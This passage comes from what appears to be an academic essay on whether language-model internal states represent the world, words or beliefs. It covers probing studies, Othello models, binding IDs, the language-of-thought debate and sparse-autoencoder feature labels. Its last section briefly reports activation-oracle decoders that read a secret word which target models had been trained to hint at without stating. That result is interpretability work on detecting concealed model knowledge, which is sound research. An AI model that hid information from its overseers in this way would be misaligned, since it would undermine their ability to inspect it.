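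Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* is the probe's prediction and *ȳ* is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than superficial statistics and had "the basic ingredients of a world model".

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same test on much simpler vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, which depends only on which other words tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in a name, so no network processed the name. He also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places or people with the same name.

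| Vectors | Latitude / longitude (*R*²) | Median error for places | Year of death (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Some of the associations behind these scores are easy to recognize. The vectors for eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "centred", and the vectors for western places are closer to the one for "ucla", though neither word specifies a longitude.

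A probe can also score highly without finding a map. Knowing only which country each place is in, and always guessing that country's average position, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, predictions from Llama-2-7B correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 and 0.23), though better than those from simple word vectors (0.06 and 0.05). When Barenholtz trained the probes without one continent and tested them on it, they did worse than guessing the average with every kind of vector. This is some evidence against the model having a map of the world, but a probe could also fail this test because it had learned to recognize countries instead of finding the map.

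These results undermine the inference that if a probe succeeds, the state it reads is about places rather than words. They don't show that the states are about words, and Barenholtz does not claim that they do. A sailor who works out her latitude from the height of the Pole Star has a belief about her latitude, although all her evidence concerns a star. Similarly, a model could learn about places entirely from word associations. To find out whether it has, researchers need to know how it uses the information, which they cannot learn by comparing probes.

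### Models that learn board games

Research on the board game Othello provides better evidence of use. Two players take turns placing discs and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style model trained on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of a board. Probes could read the board position from the model's states, and altering those states changed the moves it predicted.

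A later analysis, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe could decode the board if it classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". Suppose a state's value along some direction is positive when the disc on a given square belongs to the player about to move, and negative when it belongs to the opponent. For a black disc, this value is positive on Black's turns and negative on White's, so a linear probe for "black" has no consistent direction to use across the game. Once the researchers knew the "mine" and "yours" directions, they could control the model's predicted moves with simple vector arithmetic.

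The result extends beyond one small model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The models reached up to 99% accuracy at what Yuan and Søgaard call unsupervised grounding, which roughly means linking the models' internal states to the board without labelled examples.

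These experiments show that a model trained to predict a sequence can learn to infer a situation that the sequence never describes. But the list of moves determines the position, so one can also describe the state as a summary of the moves. Othello cannot have an equivalent of the Kraków case, because the board cannot change while the list of moves stays the same. The game therefore cannot show whether a state tracks the facts when the text is wrong about them.

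### A definition of "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that keeps the world apart from the data. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *W* is a living room, and a camera turns each state of the room into an image, by a function α. The first part of the robot's network, *f*<sub>1</sub>, turns the image into an internal state. The network contains a world model if some simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, can read from that state a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan:

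- *g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*), for every *w* in *W*.

Here φ is the function that gives the correct description of each state of the room. Li and colleagues add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is learned if no equally simple function could read the description directly from the data.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function could read it from the network's output.
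- It is causal if it determines some aspect of the output.

They illustrate the last condition with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive reviews when the researchers fixed that neuron at one and negative reviews when they fixed it at zero.

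Li and colleagues doubt that Gurnee and Tegmark's results establish a learned world model, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map. Barenholtz's figures suggest that the map is partly learned. Probes on the average of a place name's input vectors in Llama-2-7B scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at a later layer.

The Warsaw state is not an emergent world model, since anyone can read the capital from the model's output. In the Kraków case, φ gives "Kraków" after the move, but the left side of the equation still gives "Warsaw" because neither the prompt nor the network has changed. Whether the model has a world model of capitals therefore depends on whether *W* includes only the actual world or also worlds in which capitals have moved. An Othello model passes the test even when *W* includes many possible positions,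 because its input specifies which one has arisen. The definition is easier to apply to situations that the input describes than to facts stored in the weights.

### Ellipses and forces

A model might also track the facts it needs for prediction without learning the law that explains them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's formula is

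- *F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three did not include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the encoding used by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. The model had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly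 (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the model received only two positions, *R*² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

There is a simple reason why a short memory favours forces. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's acceleration is approximately

- (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δ*t*².

A model given only the last two positions needs the acceleration, or something equivalent, to predict the next one. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit a curve and extend it, and in these experiments predictions were more accurate with the longer history.

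Vafa and colleagues' result is weak evidence that models represent only data, because the dimensions of an ellipse are facts about an orbit, just as forces are. Kepler was describing the planets before anyone knew Newton's law. The result does show that accurate prediction is compatible with several internal descriptions. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes only from probes, so it does not establish that the models used the quantities the probes found.

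Vafa and colleagues' Othello experiment is a more direct challenge. They gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained models on a few examples and observed how they labelled other games. A model that generalizes by board position should give the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same position. On this test, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one starting from random weights scored 0.71. The trained models also tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. This suggests that what they had learned was organized around which token may come next, at least when they took on a new task. The earlier interventions still show that a model uses information about the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues measured how models learn a new task, and a model may not draw on information that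 it uses for other tasks.

### Words, beliefs or acceptable text

Internal states might represent something other than words or the world. One other candidate is human belief, and *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues for this reading of fine-tuned models.

The other comes from Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, which treats a language model as something like a map or a scientific model and asks what people may properly use it to learn about. Ruyant answers that it represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define when they filter the training text and fine-tune the model. A chatbot's answer about Poland is then an example of what an appropriate text might contain. Taking it as a statement about Poland itself misuses the model, just as navigating Brussels with a map of Lisbon misuses the map.

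Ruyant gives three reasons, which he grants are debatable, for thinking that language models represent language rather than the world. The first is that many tokens are fragments of words, but this is no more decisive here than in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. The second is that the models learn from texts rather than from measurements of the world, but a historian can also model a medieval town's economy entirely from documents. The third is that their makers call them models of language, but those makers now train and test chatbots for factual accuracy. If norms of use determine what a model represents, as Ruyant believes, this practice counts against his conclusion. His account also concerns the model as a whole, so it is compatible with a state inside the model tracking real capitals to help produce acceptable text.

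Each reading would be in trouble if researchers or users observed certain things:

| What the model or state represents | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The world | Fitting the states more closely to real capitals helps the model less than fitting them to common word pairs |
| Statistics of words | Asked to write as someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model writes "Sydney" but relies on an earlier state that carries "Canberra" |
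| Human beliefs | A state follows the results of tests even where the people who wrote the text and rated the answers were mistaken |
| Appropriate linguistic productions | Makers and users settle on a practice of treating answers as statements of fact and correcting them against the facts |

The second observation would not be decisive, because "Canberra" also appears beside "capital of Australia" in many texts, and a defender of the statistical reading could say that the state tracks this more specific pattern. To answer that, researchers would need a case where the training text is usually wrong but the model can work out the truth from other things it has learned. Unlike the others, the last observation concerns people's practices, so no experiment on a model's states could provide it.

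### Tools, code and robots

Some kinds of training produce the mismatches required for these tests. The expression 3 / 2 gives 1 in Python 2, an older version of a programming language, and 1.5 in Python 3. Suppose most of a model's training text follows the old rule, but developers then run the model's programs in Python 3 and reward those that work. Training now favours states that lead the model to expect 1.5, regardless of the rule in the text or what any rater remembers. This is like the Kraków case, except that the correction comes from outside the text. If researchers found such a state and showed that the model used it, both the statistical and human-belief readings of that state would be hard to defend. But running programs checks facts about computers, so it would not correct the model's answer about Poland.

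A chatbot with a search tool could correct that answer by finding an official announcement of the move and replying "Kraków". This alone would not change what its stored state for "Warsaw" represents, because the weights stay the same during the search and the announcement is more text. If developers also rewarded the model for answers that matched up-to-date records, training could change that state, but Cojocariu's complaint about human raters would then apply to whoever wrote the records.

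The results of a robot's actions can affect its training without anyone describing them first, although Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that having a body is enough by itself. Some evidence from simpler systems suggests that learning through action can produce internal maps. A 2023 study by Erik Wijmans and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found map-like representations in the memories of artificial agents that learned to navigate without sight. Those agents were not language models, so a match with patterns in text cannot explain their maps.

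## Does the model have an inner code that names things?

Gubelmann set the grounding problem aside for language models partly because he saw no reason to think they work with inner symbols. He granted that decisive reasons to think they do would reopen the problem. Models have changed a good deal since then, and researchers have learned more about how they keep track of the people and objects in a text.

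### The language of thought and the dilemma for neural networks

In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) compare Fodor's language of thought to the machine language of a computer. Sentences in a language of thought have constituents, which are parts that the system can take out and use elsewhere. "Has a toupee" is a constituent of "The candidate from Trenton has a toupee", but "Trenton has" is not. Pictures lack such constituents. One can delete the word "red" from "a red dog", but the red part of a picture of a red dog also shows the dog.

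Productivity, the ability to form an unlimited number of thoughts from finitely many concepts, seems to require rules that can apply to their own results. Sceptics object that there is no direct evidence of this ability, because nobody lives long enough to think infinitely many thoughts. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. According to the inner-code hypothesis, this is because the two thoughts have the same parts in different places.

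In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned these arguments into a dilemma for neural networks. As Millière and Buckner put it, either a network is not systematic and productive, or it is and merely implements a classical symbol system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Gubelmann's argument works only if the second option is false of language models, because a network that implements an inner language has symbols that may need grounding. Gubelmann points out that language models are statistical neural networks with no intrinsic symbolic structure. But this does not rule out the second option, since a network could acquire such a structure in training.

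Some researchers reject the dilemma. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that symbolic systems worked only on constrained, well-defined problems and could not handle natural language, which depends heavily on context. If they are right, a network might handle language well because it is not a symbol system.

### How systematic are the models?

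Researchers usually test systematicity by leaving certain combinations out of the training data. For example, a model might see phrases like "on the table" in the object of a sentence, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table", but never in the subject, and then have to analyse "The cake on the table burned". Millière and Buckner describe work from 2022 in which standard transformers were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures but failed almost completely at new structures. A 2024 study traced part of this failure to accidental features of the test, such as a structure always occurring in the same position in the training examples. When the researchers removed these features without changing the meaning of the examples, the models did much better.

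Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small invented languages, and it learned to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It followed new instructions as accurately as people and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations and could not handle more repetitions than its training had included. These failures count against the model if the standard is an ideal symbol system, but less clearly if the standard is people, who are not perfectly systematic either.

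The most recent model in Gubelmann's evidence was GPT-3.5, which scored 0.694 on a test of inferences about clinical trials. A much smaller BERT model trained for the task scored 0.690. He also cited a 2021 study of Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, which found that greater size helped less with logic and mathematics than with many other tasks. These results no longer describe the best models. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks in advanced mathematics and programming. Training data may include some benchmark questions, though copying could not explain a proof that nobody had written before.

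The improvement is uneven. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) used a controlled set of grammatical transformations and found that models were still limited in combining what they had learned in new ways. This is a difficulty for the view that models have a language of thought, because a rule that operates on the form of symbols should work for any symbols of that form. The behaviour of current models gives researchers something to explain, which Gubelmann thought was missing, but they have to look at the models' internal states to show that the explanation is a symbol system.

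### Keeping track of who lives where

Suppose a model reads "Alice lives in the capital city of Poland. Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand" and has to say which city Alice lives in. It needs the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and it also has to connect Alice with Poland and Bob with Thailand. It can't have stored these connections in its weights, because it has only just read about them. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

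Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts like this one, mostly in the model LLaMA-30b. They propose that the model marks each person and the matching country with the same "binding ID", a vector that it adds to the states for both words:

| Word | Internal state |
|---|---|
| Alice | *f*<sub>E</sub>(Alice) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(0) |
| Poland | *f*<sub>A</sub>(Poland) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(0) |
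| Bob | *f*<sub>E</sub>(Bob) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(1) |
| Thailand | *f*<sub>A</sub>(Thailand) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(1) |

The *f* vectors carry information about the particular person or country, and the *b* vectors carry the ID, which is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. People and countries have separate versions of each ID (the subscripts E and A stand for "entity" and "attribute"). When a question mentions Alice, the model retrieves her ID, finds the country with the matching ID and outputs its capital.

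If this is right, replacing the state for "Poland" with the state for the first country in another text, say Japan, should move Alice to Tokyo and leave Bob in Bangkok. These swaps had the predicted effect. Feng and Steinhardt also edited the information about word order so that the model treated the two people's states as if they had swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply pairing each person with the nearest country.

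The most direct test exchanged the IDs and left everything else alone. Feng and Steinhardt first estimated the difference between the two IDs for countries, *b*<sub>A</sub>(1) − *b*<sub>A</sub>(0), by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the state for the first country and subtracted it from the state for the second, and did the same for people. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text:

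| Change to the states | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' IDs exchanged | 0% | 3% |
| People's IDs exchanged | 0% | 1% |
| Both exchanged | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

The model almost always gave each person the other's city, whereas a damaged model would have answered at random and been right about half the time. Exchanging both sets of IDs restored the original answers.

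The IDs also work outside the task that produced them. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones from other tasks. IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy and those from a task about fruit gave 80%, compared with 88% for the original IDs and 33% for guessing. They also found a question-answering task in which the model connected things differently, so the mechanism is not universal.

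### Learned links and mixed mechanisms

Transformers have no built-in mechanism for binding variables to values, so they have to learn it in training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a model on short programs with lines such as "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b", and asked it for the value of one variable. Finding the answer could take up to four steps, and each program also contained irrelevant chains of assignments. At first the model answered with random numbers. It then adopted a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally it learned to follow the chains systematically. Classical symbol systems perform this kind of operation with memory addresses. The result shows that a transformer can learn it, but since the model was trained only on this task, it doesn't show that chatbots have.

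In ordinary language models, binding is less tidy. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on longer lists. In a short version of their task, the model reads what each of four people loves and has to say what Tim loves. The researchers then replace the state at the last token with the corresponding state from a second text, which matches people and food or drink differently and asks about Ann:

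| Place in the list | First text (question about Tim) | Second text (question about Ann) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| 2 | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
| 3 | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| 4 | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |

They designed the texts so that the new answer would reveal what the copied state contained:

| What the copied state contains | Answer to the first question |
|---|---|
| A position: "the second pair" | jam |
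| The name in the question: "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

The models used all three kinds of information. With 20 pairs or groups in the list, position was decisive near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the models often picked a neighbour of the right group. The name and the pointer were more precise there. In Gemma 2 2B, a formula combining all three predicted the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50).

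*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this use of several mechanisms in parallel as a difference between models and human thinkers. The parallel mechanisms also make models less like a textbook symbol system, which would look up the pair in the same way wherever it appeared in the list. But a symbol system can run on unreliable parts, so a model with this mixture of mechanisms could still be one.

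### Does a binding ID refer to anyone?

A binding ID by itself is not a name for Alice, because the model gives the same ID to whoever comes first in another text. A cloakroom similarly reuses a numbered ticket for a different coat every night, and the ticket connects a coat with its owner without describing either.

Even so, the ID might refer within a single text, just as "the former" refers even though it picks out different people in different texts. But English speakers have norms for using that phrase, and there are none for binding IDs. A teleosemanticist could say instead that the ID's function is to keep information about one person together, or only to connect certain words. Either function would explain equally well what happens when IDs are swapped.

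A further result from Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggests that the pointer, at least, refers to a word rather than a thing. They changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text never mentions. When they copied the state from just before the model retrieved its answer, the model did not say "cod", but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. The earlier state was therefore a pointer to a word in the text, and it failed when that word was missing. A name does not need an earlier mention, since someone can use "Warsaw" in a conversation where nobody has mentioned the city.

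A better test would separate people from the words for them. In the texts above, each person appears once before the question, under one name, so the results would be the same whether the IDs track people or words. Researchers could use a text such as "Bob is a doctor. His neighbour, also called Bob, is a teacher. The doctor has a dog." If the IDs track people, the two occurrences of "Bob" should have different IDs, and "the doctor" should share an ID with the first. Giving "the doctor" the second Bob's ID should then make the model say that the teacher has the dog. If the IDs only connect words that occur together, the last sentence should get a new ID.

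Passing this test would show that the model keeps track of individuals in a text, including ones it has just invented and named. The model would presumably do the same with a story about two people who never existed, so passing would not show that the IDs refer to real people.

### Complex structures in a simple format

A model that can track individuals might do so without anything like sentences inside it. In a 2026 article that Sprevak and Fallon summarize, Colin Klein argues that language models can represent complex structures, such as those of grammar or of causes in the world, even though their internal formats are much simpler than ours. Klein's earlier draft, *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), sets out the reasoning in detail.

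Klein defines a format by the operations a system can perform on it and what those operations leave unchanged. A set has members but no order, so a system cannot sort it. A list has an order, and a tree or graph has more structure still. A photograph of a family tree carries the same information as a tree stored in a computer, but a program cannot add a child to the photograph and have the rest of the tree adjust. So a system can represent a structure without its representation having that structure. Klein holds that cognitive science has shown that human language needs formats richer than a list, and argues that transformers have at most a list.

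His argument relies on two facts about the architecture. Without special additions, a transformer is indifferent to the order of its input. If *X* is the sequence of token vectors and *P* is any reordering, then

- *T*(*PX*) = *P* *T*(*X*),

which means that shuffling the input only shuffles the output. Developers therefore have to add information about each token's position to its vector. Most chatbots also use a mask that stops tokens from receiving information from later ones. If *X*[*n*] is the first *n* tokens, then

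- *T*(*X*[*n*]) ≈ *T*(*X*)[*n*],

so nothing that comes later can change the states for the earlier tokens. Compare "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but the state for "fish" is the same in both, because the difference comes only afterwards. Klein concludes that the model cannot go back and put the word in its proper place in a grammatical tree.

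He grants that the argument is not conclusive. A later token's state could contain the whole tree up to that point, but he sees no obvious mechanism for this. The work on binding suggests a simpler mechanism. A model can leave marks on earlier tokens and later use attention to look up the matching ones, so no single state has to contain the whole structure. Ordinary computers also store trees in a numbered sequence of memory cells, by writing the address of one cell in another.

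This doesn't refute Klein, because a table that pairs each person with a country is one of his simplest formats, simpler even than a list. The chains in Wu and colleagues' programs come closer to a richer format, because the model has to use the result of one lookup to make the next, but they lack the branching structure of a sentence. Mallory suggests in *Representation in LLMs* that one network can have several formats. If so, a network could use a simple format for most purposes and a richer one for a few.

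### Has the grounding problem returned?

Porot and Mandelbaum list six features that tend to occur together in a language of thought, though a particular inner language may lack some of them. They make a useful checklist for models:

| Feature | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Separable parts | Researchers can change a binding ID and leave the country alone, but IDs that lie close together blur into each other |
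| Parts that stay the same in different roles | Untested here, since people are always residents and countries are always places to live |
| Predicates applied to subjects | An ID connects Alice with Poland without saying whether she lives there or was born there |
| Logical words such as "not" and "if" | Models reason with them in text, but the binding experiments do not look for them inside |
| Automatic inference by form | Following chains of assignments is a simple case |
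| Abstract contents such as justice | Models discuss them, which does not reveal the format |

The case for reopening the problem is that the explanatory need Gubelmann asked for now exists. Models reason far better than those he considered, and swapping two small vectors inside a model changes its answers about who lives where. That effect is hard to describe without referring to separate, reusable parts. If those parts are symbols, then on his own terms we have to ask what connects them to the world.

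The argument against an inner code is that the findings do not supply the decisive reasons he asked for. Binding IDs form a continuous range, several rough mechanisms contribute to binding, and the experiments have not found inner predicates or logical words. The results can be predicted from vectors and attention without positing a language. Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether such findings amount to a language of thought.

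The second answer is better supported, but it means Gubelmann can no longer say that there is no reason to look for inner symbols, only that nobody has shown that models have them. The binding experiments also separate each state into two parts that raise different questions. The ID is most like a symbol in a formal system, and how it connects words in a text can be explained without any link to the world. The other part carries the information that the country is Poland, and the question of what makes it about Poland arises whether or not it belongs to an inner language.

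## Can internal states be put into human words?

Researchers usually say what an internal state is about by giving it a label. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic reported a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature here is a direction or other pattern in activation space that researchers link to a concept. The label is an English phrase, usually written by another language model, and it can be wrong.

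### What would make a label right

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a definition by Freiesleben. On this definition, part of a model represents a human concept if it meets two conditions:

- The part becomes active when the input contains instances of the concept.
- Changing the part changes the role of the concept in the output.

These are roughly the information and use conditions. The condition about activity is too weak, because a part that is active on every word is also active on every mention of coffee. Ronge and colleagues found a feature with a label about climate change that was active on more than 96% of tokens. A good label therefore also has to fit the cases where the feature is inactive.

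The definition also does not account for error. When a "coffee" feature responds to the word "coffin", either the feature has misfired or the label is wrong, and the two conditions do not determine which.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Two hypotheses motivate the search for features. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes each feature as a direction in activation space. According to the superposition hypothesis, it encodes more features than its states have dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write a state *x* as a sum of feature directions:

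- *x* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>m</sub>*f*<sub>m</sub>.

Each *f* is a direction and each *a* is its strength, which is nearly always zero. The number of features, *m*, is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Suppose a model's states have only two entries but encode three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: coffee (1, 0), funerals (−0.5, 0.87) and tennis (−0.5, −0.87). The first entry depends on all three features, so nobody could read "coffee" from it alone. Similarly, single neurons in real models often respond to several unrelated concepts.

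A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's states from a few active features. Its encoder turns a state *x* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and its decoder turns *z* into an approximation *x̂* of the original state:

- *z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)
- *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the *W*s and *b*s are weights that the autoencoder learns. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the average, over many states, of the loss

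- ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>).

The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding, while the other term penalizes activity and so pushes most strengths to zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. If an autoencoder has found the three directions in the example, λ is 0.1 and the *b*s are zero, it gives these results:

| Text about | State | Strengths (coffee, funerals, tennis) | Rebuilt state | Loss |
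|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Coffee at a funeral | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

When both topics occur, their overlapping directions interfere, and the rebuilt state is half as long as the original. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

### From directions to labels

An autoencoder produces unnamed directions, called features, and there are far too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore give a language model some passages in which a feature is active and have it write a short description. To score the description, they test how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active in other passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a method called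 fuzzing, which takes less compute. Certain words in a passage are marked, and the model judges from the description whether the feature is active on those words. Both scores test only whether a description captures what activates a feature, not what effect the feature has.

Ronge and colleagues examined labels of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B and found that some were good. For example, a feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened the feature, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

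A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" fit its label less well, because it was active on the token "coff" and so also responded to "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The original model wrote about a coffin, while the altered one used words such as "casket". The altered model could still describe a burial, so the feature seems to concern a string of letters rather than drinks or funerals.

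The labels were also poor at distinguishing features. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label. Only two of the lists drew the strongest response from the feature whose label they matched. One of the five features, labelled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone. These examples show that a plausible label needs checking against both unusual inputs and interventions, but the examples were hand-picked, so how common bad labels are remains unknown.

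### Coffee, or coffee and coffins?

The layer 29 feature is a clear case of Fodor's disjunction problem. It might represent coffee and be mistaken about coffins, or it might represent coffee-or-coffins and never be mistaken. It might also represent the token "coff". Each theory of content would settle the matter differently:

| Theory of content | What decides | Likely answer for this feature |
|---|---|---|
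| Purely informational | What its activity reliably indicates | The token "coff" |
| Teleosemantic | Which information training kept it for | "Coff", if it helped predict text about both drinks and burials |
| Structural | Which match between its relations to other states and relations in some domain the model exploits | Untested |
| Conceptual role | What the model infers from it, for example that something is a drink | Untested |
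| Deflationary | What the researcher wants to explain | "Coffee" for finding texts about drinks, "coff" for predicting interventions |

A word like "coffers" could help to show whether a feature represents "coff" or "coffee or coffin", provided that the model splits it in the same way. But even a feature that never responded to coffins could be about either the drink or the word "coffee", because the drink affects the feature through people's words and then tokens. Landau and Keren describe the same difficulty for a brain state that a dog causes through reflected light and an image on the retina.

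### Different autoencoders, different features

These theories all need something that carries the content, and an autoencoder's features may not be the right units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether autoencoders find a unique and complete list of indivisible features. They inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, mostly for GPT-2. Some of the added features improved the rebuilt states, so the smaller autoencoders had missed information. Others mostly repeated information the smaller autoencoders already had.

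Leask and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on another autoencoder's feature directions, and it broke many of them into parts. A direction for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The penalty on activity helps explain such combinations. Suppose that a blue square produces the state (1, 1), with blue as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1). The penalty for using both features is λ × 2. A single "blue square" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the same state at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to λ × 1.41. A large autoencoder has room for many such combinations, so it may learn them even if the model encodes colour and shape separately.

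The features an autoencoder learns depend on the random numbers from which training begins, as well as on its size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those numbers. For one part of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that subspaces, the regions that groups of features span, can recur even when the individual features do not. Information about coffee might therefore have a stable place in the model even if no single unit represents "coffee".

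Such results challenge Egan's realism about vehicles, because two autoencoders can divide the same activity differently and both divisions may be useful. She could respond that the recurring subspaces are the vehicles.

### Good scores for random features

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, especially with larger models, labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for the features of trained models. But features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas those in the later layers of trained models responded to more varied ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports only small similarities between the features of trained and randomized versions of a small model. Trained models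 therefore contain something that random ones lack, but the usual label scores do not measure it.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. This is less damaging to the case for autoencoders than it sounds, because one partly random type could adjust its random directions as long as their cosine similarity to the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction adjusted within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to one that training favours.

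Their test on artificial data is harder to explain away. They built states from 3,200 known features and checked how many the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variation in the states. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

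### Decoders that answer in sentences

Some newer methods skip the list of features and train a language model to describe activations directly. In the task known as LatentQA, a decoder receives internal states from a target model together with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders for questions of many kinds. They insert a target state *v* at a placeholder in the decoder's prompt by changing the decoder's own state *h* there to

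- *h* + ‖*h*‖*v* / ‖*v*‖.

The inserted vector has the same length as *h*. The decoders learned from about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after it. Researchers score the answers against facts they already know. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states.

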